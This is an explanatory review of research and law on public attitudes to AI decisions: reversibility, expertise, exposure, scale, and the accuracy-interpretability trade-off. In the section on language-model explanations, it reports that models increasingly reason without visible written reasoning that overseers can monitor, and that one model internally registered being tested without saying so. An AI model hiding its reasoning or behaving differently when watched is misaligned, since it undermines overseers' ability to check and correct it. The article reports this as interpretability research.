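# How reversibility, expertise, personal exposure and scale shape attitudes to AI decisions

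## The four features and how attitudes to AI decisions are measured

An AI decision is one that an AI system makes about a person or a group, or recommends to a human who then makes it. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists study how the public judges such decisions. Four features of a decision recur in their work and in ethical and legal rules for AI: reversibility, required expertise, personal exposure and scale.

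AI decisions can differ widely, as two cases show. In the first, an airline has a few empty seats, and an AI ranks standby passengers by how urgently they need to board. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, put this case to participants in several experiments. In the second, a donor kidney becomes available, and an AI picks the patient who will get it. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat kidney allocation as a current use of AI. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, had earlier asked about a related case, the kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors do not match them swap donors with one another. Computers were arranging some of those swaps at the time.

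| Feature | Meaning | Standby seat | Donor kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | How far people can undo a decision and its consequences afterwards | The plane leaves, but the airline can rebook the passenger and pay for the delay | Surgeons cannot move a transplanted kidney to the patient who needed it more |
| Required expertise | How much skill or training people think a human would need to decide well | Little: gate staff can work from a list and a few rules | Years of medical training |
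| Personal exposure | How likely a person is to be subject to the decision | Moderate for anyone who often flies standby | Low for most people, high for someone with failing kidneys |
| Scale | The number of people a decision or a system affects | A handful per flight, many thousands across an airline | A few candidates per organ, in time a whole waiting list |

Most of these entries are judgement calls. For example, a passenger who misses a parent's last hours because of the ranking would not call that decision reversible. Scale can mean the number of people affected by a single decision or by the system that makes thousands of them, and respondents asked how many people an AI affects may have either in mind.

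### Stakes, scarcity and familiarity

Stakes are how much a decision matters to the welfare of those it affects. The kidney case combines high stakes with irreversibility, but a decision can have either without the other. An insurer's system that refuses to pay for an operation threatens grave harm, but a successful appeal before the operation date reverses the refusal. When a photo app permanently deletes the wrong duplicate, the loss is irreversible but trivial.

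A decision involves scarcity when it allocates something that there is not enough of for everyone. Both the seat and the kidney are scarce, so scarcity cannot explain why somebody would treat the two cases differently. Nussberger and colleagues varied scarcity and stakes separately in a story about an AI that decides who gets a flu vaccine. The flu was either mild or deadly, and the vaccine supply was either ample or very limited. Scarcity and stakes are hard to separate outside such stories. Almost everything that involved a scarce resource on the researchers' earlier list of real AI applications also involved high stakes.

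Familiarity with computers making such decisions is easy to confuse with personal exposure to the decisions. Kramer and colleagues measured familiarity by asking people how much they had heard about or experienced computers doing the task, whereas Nussberger and colleagues measured exposure by asking people how likely they were to be affected themselves. A transplant nurse with healthy kidneys may know the allocation software well and never be subject to it, while a job applicant whose CV an AI filters out may have no idea that such systems exist. Kramer's participants leaned more towards computers where they were more familiar with them, so a researcher who confused the two measures would attribute an effect of familiarity to exposure.

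### Interpretability and accuracy

Interpretability is how far people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. Researchers usually say "explainable" when they question the public, but their definitions vary. Nussberger and colleagues told participants in 2019 that the decision of an explainable AI "can be explained in non-technical terms". In January 2021 they replaced the word with "understandable" for two further samples, to check that the results did not depend on the wording. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) uses a finer scale. Full explainability means that one can trace the system's reasoning from start to end, and partial explainability means that one knows which variables matter but not how.

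Accuracy is the share of a system's decisions that are correct. A single percentage doesn't show which kind of mistake a system makes, so *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* (2022), an article on a national survey in Australia, describes accuracy as avoiding both false positives and false negatives. For example, a system that allocates kidneys can choose a patient whose body rejects the organ, or pass over one who would have done well with it. Accuracy also presupposes a correct answer. In the standby case, Nussberger and colleagues told participants that accuracy meant correctly determining who needed to board urgently. This definition assumes that urgency should decide who gets the seat, which passengers might well dispute, since the seat could also go to whoever has waited longest.

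An interpretability-accuracy trade-off is a choice between a system that is easier to understand and one that makes fewer mistakes. Specialists disagree about how often this choice arises in practice, but people can still state a preference.

### Three questions

Researchers have asked the public three things about AI decisions, and the answers are not interchangeable.

To measure whether people want an AI to make a decision at all, Kramer and colleagues had them complete a sentence saying that decisions of a certain kind "should be made by", using a seven-point scale from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans". They also asked who was likely to make the best decisions, because somebody may believe that a computer would choose kidney recipients better and still want a doctor to do it. Algorithm aversion means choosing a human's decision or advice over an algorithm's even when the algorithm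 does at least as well. More recently, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, surveyed 197 people on which possible uses of AI they found acceptable and why.

Nussberger and colleagues asked participants to rate how important it is that an AI is interpretable, from "not at all important" to "extremely important", assuming that it performs accurately. Keswani and colleagues described three kinds of AI to 150 people in the United States: one that cannot give a true account of how it reached its output, one that explains a line of reasoning foreign to humans, and one that reasons as a thoughtful, informed person would. Participants then chose among the three for a range of tasks, knowing that all were equally accurate. In both studies, participants could therefore favor an interpretable AI without giving up any accuracy.

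Two studies asked people to trade accuracy against explainability. Nussberger and colleagues used a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate and not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable and not at all accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues offered three systems: one less accurate than human experts that explains itself fully, one as accurate as the experts that explains itself partly, and one more accurate than the experts that gives no explanation. The slider shows whether people favour accuracy or explainability, but a position two thirds of the way along it does not correspond to a number of extra mistakes they would tolerate.

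A person can rate explanations as important and still choose a system that doesn't give them. In the kidney scenario, 13 of van der Veer's 36 participants thought it at least fairly important that the individual receives an explanation, yet 33 voted for the most accurate system, which gives none. Those votes don't establish approval of AI in that role, because the ballot listed three automated systems and no human alternative.

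### How the studies work

An opinion survey asks a large sample the same question. The Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce, a British charity, commissioned one in which 2,074 adults said how comfortable they were with fully automating more decisions as the systems become more accurate and consistent. Such a survey measures how common an attitude is, but it is a poor guide to which features of the decision produce it, because the wording doesn't vary between respondents.

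In a vignette experiment, researchers write a short description of a case and vary its details at random. Suppose everyone reads about the AI that ranks standby passengers. A random half also read that staff can change the ranking until the doors close, and the other half read that it is final. The two halves are otherwise alike, so if the first half accept the AI more readily on average, by more than chance would produce, the difference in wording is the cause. Researchers can vary several details together, but the number of versions grows fast. Four features with two levels each make 16 vignettes. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making*, a vignette study from outside the AI field, gives a figure of 128 versions for one detail with two levels and three details with four. With that many, each participant may have to read only a subset.

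Researchers can show both versions of a vignette to the same person (a within-person comparison) or one version to each of two groups (a between-person comparison). Within-person comparisons need a smaller sample because they remove the noise that comes from some people giving higher ratings than others. But seeing both versions can change people's answers. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) describes an experiment by Gneezy about a car salesman who lies about the state of a car, at a cost to the buyer of either $250 or $1,000. Of the people who read only the $250 version, 36% called that lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who judged both versions, presumably because it looked milder beside the larger lie. A between-person design is therefore better for predicting the judgement of someone who meets one AI decision at a time, such as a patient, and a within-person design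 is better for someone who compares many, such as a legislator.

A choice experiment, also called conjoint analysis, makes people choose repeatedly between options whose attributes vary at random. A participant might see two kidney systems side by side:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 90% | 95% |
| Explanation for the patient | Full | None |
| Review by a doctor | Within a day | None |

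Each new pair has different values, and participants make perhaps ten choices in total. Across all participants, the researchers calculate how much each attribute raises the chance that people choose a system. This lets them measure trade-offs between attributes, which they can't do with a slider. If a full explanation raises the chance by 10 percentage points and each extra point of accuracy raises it by 2, then a full explanation affects the average participant's choice about as much as five extra points of accuracy.

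All of this concerns what people say about imagined cases. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) offers a rare comparison of such answers with real behaviour. Some Swiss municipalities used to vote by secret ballot on immigrants' citizenship applications, and the survey experiments used the same attributes that voters had read on their leaflets. A conjoint design showing two applicants side by side came closest to the real votes, with estimates that were on average within 2 percentage points of the actual effects. Whether this carries over to AI is uncertain. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) gives theoretical reasons why intentions match behaviour less well when personal risk is high, and the kidney case involves more personal risk than most imagined choices.

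A citizens' jury is slower and much smaller than a survey. Over several days, a group that mirrors the population hears expert witnesses, deliberates and votes. Van der Veer and colleagues studied two juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, each with 18 jurors who sat for five days and received £500. Some witnesses argued for a position and others gave a neutral account. The jurors' votes are therefore informed judgements, which surveys rarely obtain. But 36 people are too few for a precise estimate of national opinion, and the scenarios differed in more than their subject, because the healthcare witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, whereas the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems.

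### Why a measured feature is weaker evidence than a varied one

Nussberger and colleagues varied stakes and scarcity at random, but they only measured the four features: participants rated how reversible each decision was, how much expertise it needed, how likely it was to affect them and how many people it affected. Suppose that people who rate the standby ranking as reversible also accept the AI more often, by 60% to 45%. Reversibility may have persuaded them. It is just as possible that people who already like AI assume its mistakes are easy to fix, or that frequent flyers have seen airlines rebook passengers and are also at ease with automated systems. In its simplest form the problem is a sum:

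observed difference = effect of the feature + difference that would have existed anyway

If 10 of the 15 points would have existed anyway, reversibility accounts for only 5. List calls this kind of pre-existing difference selection bias and shows that random assignment removes it, because chance then determines who reads which version.

Kramer and colleagues found that familiarity and a preference for computers went together. They then gave new participants an article about kidney exchanges, randomly varying whether it included a statement that some exchanges already used computers, and whether it included another that computers were believed to achieve higher success rates. Participants' opinions shifted towards computers after reading, even among those whose article contained neither statement, so learning that computers already do the job cannot be the whole cause.

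Randomly varying one feature can also change how participants see other features of the decision. Saying that a kidney decision is final, for example, may make it seem more serious as well as less reversible, and the experiment then can't separate the effect of reversibility from that of the stakes. Careful researchers keep the stakes the same in every version of the text, or ask participants afterwards how serious they thought the decision was.

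### Effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert a difference between two averages into Cohen's *d*, which expresses it in standard deviations (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average):

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If people rate the importance of an explanation at 4.0 for the kidney and 3.5 for the seat, with a standard deviation of 1, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary and prefers to compare an effect with others in the same field. He also describes a more intuitive way to read *d*, as the probability that a randomly chosen person from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other.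 This probability is 50% when there is no effect and, if the answers follow a bell curve, about 64% when *d* is 0.5.

Within-person studies need extra care because some researchers divide instead by the standard deviation of people's changes in rating. People who give high ratings in one version tend to do so in the other, so the changes vary less than the ratings. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings, the same half-point difference gives a *d* of 0.79.

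Effect size is also distinct from statistical significance, which depends heavily on the number of answers. In the slider experiments of Nussberger and colleagues, the effect of stakes was significant both in November 2019, when each participant saw every version (*d* = 0.12), and in August 2021, when each saw only one (*d* = 0.06). A *d* of 0.06 means that someone who read a high-stakes version leaned further towards accuracy than someone who read a low-stakes version about 52% of the time. Lakens warns against dismissing effects just because they are small, since a measure that reliably reduced suicides with a *d* of 0.1 would be well worth having, but a shift in the position of a slider matters much less than saving lives.

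## Ethical and legal frameworks that use these features

Nussberger and colleagues cite an ethical framework for only one of the four features, reversibility. They took required expertise from psychological experiments on when people rely on algorithms, and personal exposure and scale from an American opinion survey. Laws and official guidelines use reversibility and scale far more than personal exposure or required expertise, and they sometimes give these terms different meanings than Nussberger and colleagues do.

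### Taking a task back from a machine

The framework cited for reversibility is *AI4People* (2018), by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, the work of a European expert committee. The committee compared 47 AI principles from six existing sets and sorted them under five headings. Four come from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. The committee added the fifth, explicability, which covers how a system works and who is responsible for how it works.

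Floridi and colleagues treat reversibility as part of autonomy. They argue that people should keep the power to choose which decisions they hand over, and that "the autonomy of machines should be restricted and made intrinsically reversible" in case people need to take control back. Their example is a pilot who switches off the autopilot and flies the plane. People may give up control for reasons such as efficacy, as long as they can change their minds later.

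This principle is about taking a task back from an AI, whereas Nussberger and colleagues asked participants how reversible the AI's decisions were. An airline satisfies the principle if its gate staff can switch off the ranking software and go back to a paper list, but that doesn't help the passenger who missed yesterday's flight. Conversely, an email provider probably couldn't manage without its spam filter, yet a user can recover a wrongly filtered message with one click.

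Floridi and colleagues address the consequences of decisions separately, in their recommendations, where they call for a process to remedy or compensate for wrongs caused by AI. They suggest an AI ombudsperson, a guided complaints procedure and compulsory liability insurance. Compensation is a weaker remedy than reversal because, for example, a payment doesn't provide a kidney to a patient who was wrongly passed over for a transplant.

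*AI4People* warns that malfunctions become more dangerous if doctors or pilots lose their skills because machines do the work. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply principal-agent theory, which studies delegation to agents whom the delegator cannot fully monitor. They argue that as a government replaces staff with AI, it loses the knowledge it would need to do the work itself, which makes the delegation harder to reverse. A benefits office that has dismissed its assessors, for example, can switch off its software, but it then has nobody to process claims.

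### Severity in the UN Guiding Principles and HUDERIA

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies in every industry and were not written with AI in mind. They are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations. Under them, a company judges the severity of a human rights harm by its scale, scope and irremediable character. Readers familiar with research on attitudes to AI may misread "scale", which here means the gravity of the harm. "Scope" means the number of people affected.

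| Term in the UN text | Meaning | Closest term in research on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How grave the harm is | Stakes |
| Scope | How many people it affects | Scale |
| Irremediable character | Limits on restoring people to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in | Low reversibility |

According to the UN human rights office's guide to the principles, a harm can be severe on one of these criteria alone. A wrong kidney allocation, for example, is severe even though it affects very few people.

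Under the principles, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited. Suppose a lender finds that one fault in its software overcharges thousands of customers by a few euros and another is about to make ten families lose their homes. It should deal with the second fault first, and it can refund the overcharged customers next month. The principles contain no formula for harder cases, such as weighing a moderate harm to a million people against a grave one to a hundred.

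HUDERIA applies similar criteria to AI. It is the Council of Europe's voluntary method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. One of its committees set out in 2021 to define such a method and a model assessment that organisations could follow, and its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA in November 2024.

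Assessors who follow HUDERIA consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of a possible harm, with "scale" again meaning gravity. Probability here is the chance that the harm occurs at all, not one person's exposure to it. Personal exposure differs between people, so it is of little use to an assessor who has to judge a system on behalf of everyone. Assessors then plan how to prevent or reduce the harms they have found.

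### Canada's four levels

Canada's rules connect reversibility to specific duties. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that federal institutions use to make or support administrative decisions about their clients. An official who signs off on the software's recommendation doesn't take the system outside the rules. The text of April 2023 has four impact levels, with these main duties:

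| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Typical reversibility and duration | Reversible, brief | Likely reversible, short-term | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | Irreversible, perpetual |
| Explanation | General, on a public website | Individual, with any refusal of a benefit or service | As for Level II | As for Level II |
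| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | As for Level III |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the institution | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Each level in the directive pairs a degree of impact with a typical degree of reversibility. The impact may be on people's rights, health, dignity or economic interests, or on an ecosystem. The directive has no separate level for a trivial but permanent loss, or for a grave one that officials can quickly undo.

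The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable and strengthened testing and monitoring. *The Button Newsletter*, which covers digital government, refers to a June 2026 compliance deadline. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that humans should be able to override the system at every level, and that from Level II upwards the individual explanation should include how human officers had used the system's output.

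#### A parking permit and a benefit

Suppose that a federal agency uses one system to issue parking permits for its sites and another to stop income support for people who no longer qualify. (A city's parking office would fall outside the directive, which binds only federal institutions.)

If the first system wrongly refuses someone a permit, that person pays for parking until the agency corrects the mistake. This is a Level I decision. Under the April 2023 duties, the agency must publish a general explanation of the system's role, the data and criteria it uses, and the main factors behind common results. The system can refuse an application without human involvement. The directive does not entitle the applicant to an individual explanation, although another law might.

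Stopping income support is harder to classify. The agency can restore the payments and pay the arrears, but it can't necessarily get an evicted claimant's flat back. That suggests Level III, which requires the agency to send each claimant a plain-language explanation with the decision. The explanation must cover the system's role, the claimant's data and their source, the criteria, the output and the main factors that justify stopping the payments, and tell the claimant how to challenge the decision. Humans must be able to intervene at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision. One could argue for Level II if payments continued during an appeal, or for Level IV if some claimants would go without essential medicine.

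In practice, officials complete a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and the score determines the system's level. An earlier version of the guidance distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. The May 2026 version also takes into account the context in which the system operates and the risks of its data. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, of which 52 are for impact, including reversibility and duration, and 55 for data. A system scoring up to 25% is at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and above that at Level IV.

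This arithmetic can weaken the link between a decision's reversibility and the agency's duties. Say the benefit system scores 95 points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. The questionnaire also awards up to 77 points for mitigation, such as consulting the people affected and keeping audit trails. If the agency earns at least 80% of these, it deducts 15% from its risk score:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75 points, and 80.75 / 169 = 48%

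The system is now at Level II, so under the April 2023 duties it can stop somebody's income without a human decision. Good mitigation may well make mistakes rarer, but it does not reduce the harm to a claimant who still loses a home because of one. Officials who do not know the answer to a question must also select the option with the lowest score, so an agency that does not know whether its decisions are reversible can score lower than one that knows they are not.

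### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act works differently. It has no ladder of duties that rises with reversibility. Instead, it attaches a common set of duties to systems that it classes as high-risk, many of which appear in a list called Annex III. Article 7 gives the European Commission the power to add uses to that list, and Article 7(2) sets out what the Commission must consider when it does. Several of these criteria resemble the four features:

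- The Commission must consider how far a system could affect many people or hit a particular group disproportionately, which corresponds to scale.
- It must consider how dependent people are on the outcome, especially if they can't reasonably opt out. This is related to personal exposure but distinct from it. Few people ever apply for asylum, so most have almost no exposure to a system that assesses applications, but those who do apply depend on it completely.
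- It must consider how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available.

Under Article 7(2) of the EU AI Act, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily corrigible or reversible. The Commission could therefore not classify a wrongful refusal of medical treatment as easily reversible just because an appeal would succeed within days. The rule prevents a company from avoiding regulation by pointing to an appeals process, but it also means that the reversibility criterion partly measures how much is at stake.

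The criteria guide the Commission in changing the list, so a person can't invoke them to demand more protection on the grounds that a decision is irreversible. Annex III already includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, so the benefit system would normally be high-risk in the EU, while the parking-permit system would not be.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a system in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A claimant who loses income support could ask for this explanation, but the driver without a permit could not.

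The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the Council of the EU notes, but its provisions apply in stages. The European Parliament approved amendments by 423 to 57 on 16 June 2026, as Mondaq's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* reports, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then gave its final approval. According to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is not one of the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so people will probably not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

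### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Until then, the main protection in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

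Whether Article 22 applies depends on the decision's effect on the person and whether a human is involved. None of the four features appears in it by name. A public authority's refusal of the parking permit arguably has a legal effect, however little money is involved, so a fully automated refusal could come under Article 22. In Canada, however, the same system would be at the lowest level.

Human involvement counts only if, as Cutter's *Explain Yourself* puts it, somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision considers all the relevant data. An official who approves two hundred terminations an hour would not meet that standard. The EU's Court of Justice has also stopped firms from avoiding Article 22 by dividing the work between them. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which De Cooman analyses, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated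 decision if the lender relies on the score almost exclusively.

People subject to such decisions can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a February 2025 ruling on the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that a complicated formula does not meet this requirement. The company has to explain, in terms the person can understand, which procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a phone company that refused a customer a contract might tell them that an income €300 higher would have led to approval. A company can sometimes give this kind of explanation without making the whole system interpretable.

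### Expertise and the price of accuracy

These criteria largely leave out required expertise. Neither the Canadian levels nor Article 7(2) depends on how much training a human would need to make the decision well. A system that reads brain scans can end up in the same category as one that checks whether an applicant has lived at an address for two years, if their impacts are similar.

Expertise appears in the safeguards instead. Canada requires outside experts to review systems at Level II and above, and staff working with higher-level systems to take training. Human reviewers under the GDPR must be competent. The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on such reviewers in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, not just the algorithm's inputs.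 Competent reviewers are hardest to find for the decisions that need the most expertise.

The rules also do not settle the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Canada's directive aims for "more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions" without ranking these aims. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. In Canada the duty to explain grows with the decision's impact, and in the EU it applies to the more consequential decisions. Neither set of rules specifies how many extra mistakes an agency may accept for a better explanation.

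Suppose the benefits agency reviews 100,000 claims a year and can choose between two systems. One is correct in 90% of cases and officials can follow its reasoning. The other is correct in 94%, but nobody can identify the main factors behind a particular result. The more accurate system would make 4,000 fewer mistakes a year. Some of the mistakes it avoided would have stopped payments to people entitled to them.

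A defender of the rules can reply that they are meant to set minimum duties, not to settle such choices. Osler's *Government of Canada’s Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) describes the Canadian rules as minimum requirements, and Floridi and colleagues call compliance with the law "the least that is required". A single rate for trading accuracy against explanation would also be hard to defend, because a mistake about a parking permit does less harm than a mistake about somebody's only income. On this view, lawmakers guarantee an explanation and leave agencies to choose the most accurate system that can provide one.

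This is a fair reply for systems that meet the minimum. If both of the agency's systems could produce the required explanation, the agency would be free to choose the more accurate one. But the second system can't identify the main factors, so the Canadian duty to state them rules it out, whether it would prevent 4,000 mistakes or 40,000. In such a case a minimum duty does require giving up accuracy for interpretability, with no limit on how much. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an explanation is worth that much.

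## Arguments for giving up accuracy to gain interpretability

An agency has to give up accuracy for interpretability only if no single system offers both. The benefits agency example assumes such a choice, with an accuracy gap of four percentage points between the two systems. Computer scientists disagree about how often real agencies face it, and the answer depends largely on the kind of data they have.

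### Whether the trade-off exists

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her argument mainly concerns structured data, tables whose columns have an obvious meaning, such as age, income or number of arrests. On such data, a short list of rules or a simple points score often performs at least as well as complicated methods like deep neural networks.

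Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative model with three rules. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

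CORELS finds its rules by searching for the list that minimises this sum:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The value of λ sets how much accuracy the algorithm will give up for interpretability. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. The Canadian and European rules do not specify a figure of this kind. The loss of accuracy is measured on the past cases from which the algorithm learns. On new cases, a shorter list may be no less accurate, because extra rules often capture chance patterns in the old data.

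COMPAS is a rather weak benchmark, since experts designed it by hand without a learning algorithm. Matching it with an interpretable model shows that the courts' complicated tool had no advantage in accuracy, but a stronger system might have had one. Rudin answers that standard machine learning methods also predict rearrest about as well as interpretable ones, across many definitions of the outcome and many types of crime.

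Interpretability can even raise accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when the researchers read the results, found errors in the records and false assumptions about them, and prepared the data again. Comparisons that run every algorithm once on the same table don't measure this benefit.

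The opposing view is strongest for images. Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor at the business school INSEAD, told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that opaque algorithms were by far the most accurate in medical imaging, but that the difference tended to be small on less complex data. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, see this as the main limit of Rudin's answer, because machine learning brings its largest benefits where the data do not come in meaningful columns. As a partial remedy, they describe a neural network that compares parts of an image with typical examples it has learned. On mammograms, such a network came close to the best accuracy available, and doctors could see which areas it had compared. It still performs far more calculations than anyone could follow, so it is interpretable only in the sense that its comparisons resemble a doctor's.

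Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness are incompatible, but a similar proof for interpretability would need a precise definition of it, and nobody has one that fits every field. Researchers therefore need to test for a trade-off in each task. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce an opaque system to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same problem. The benefits agency would then know whether its gap of four percentage points was real before debating whether it mattered.

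### Explanations from language models

Using a language model may not remove the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, even though the model can write clear explanations of its decisions. An agency could have a model assess a claim and then write the claimant a letter giving the reasons, but the letter is a further output of the model and may not describe the computation that produced the decision.

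Rudin warned of the same gap in older systems, where engineers build a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. Suppose a system predicts rearrest from age and criminal history alone. Both correlate with race in American data, so an explanatory model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race, which the original system never used. A defendant who read that explanation would be badly misinformed about how the system made its prediction.

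The gap may be widening for language models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of Claude models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model can therefore show less of its reasoning in writing. Lindsey's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, towards methods that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

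One newer method translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes the numbers inside the model in words, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. If the recovery is good, the description must contain much of the information in the numbers. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. The training rewards good recovery and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

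Such checks are necessary because a method can produce a convincing explanation when there is nothing to explain. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Several popular interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against alternatives.

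In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons (the basic computing units) in models with up to trillions of parameters. One piece of evidence is an image network whose last layer had seemed almost entirely unintelligible. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Even if the hypothesis is right, a benefits office would still have to learn how its model's neurons combined to produce the refusal of a particular claim.

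A language model's letter about a decision can be useful even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the decision was reached. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how somebody reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. If a letter refusing a claim states that the claimant earns €1,900 a month and that the limit is €1,500, the claimant can check both figures and the rule, which is enough to contest a wrong refusal. Finding out whether the model also treats people with foreign names more harshly would require knowledge of the computation or a comparison of many decisions.

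### The dispute in medicine

The ethical argument is sharpest in medicine, where a less accurate system means more missed diagnoses. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that patients should not suffer this harm merely so that their doctors can understand the system. As Hatherley and colleagues relate, London points out that doctors already use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that a treatment works matters more to patients than a theory of how it works. London writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits offset the risk to patients.

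Medical history also supports this view. Surgeons long favoured removing as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer, on the plausible theory that this would make the disease less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually refuted the theory. The surgeons could explain their decision, and the explanation helped keep a harmful practice in use.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate output leads to treatment only if a doctor reads it, believes it and acts on it. In an invented example, 100 patients have cancer. An opaque system detects 95 of the cancers, but doctors act on only 80% of its alerts, so 76 patients receive treatment. An interpretable system detects 90, and doctors act on 90% of its alerts, so 81 patients receive treatment. There is evidence for this mechanism. Studies find algorithm aversion most often among experts in the field, among people who have seen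 the algorithm make a mistake, and where the system seems opaque.

In interviews, some pathologists wanted an AI only to point out suspicious areas of an image. They would examine those areas themselves, so they cared less about the system's accuracy than an engineer might expect.

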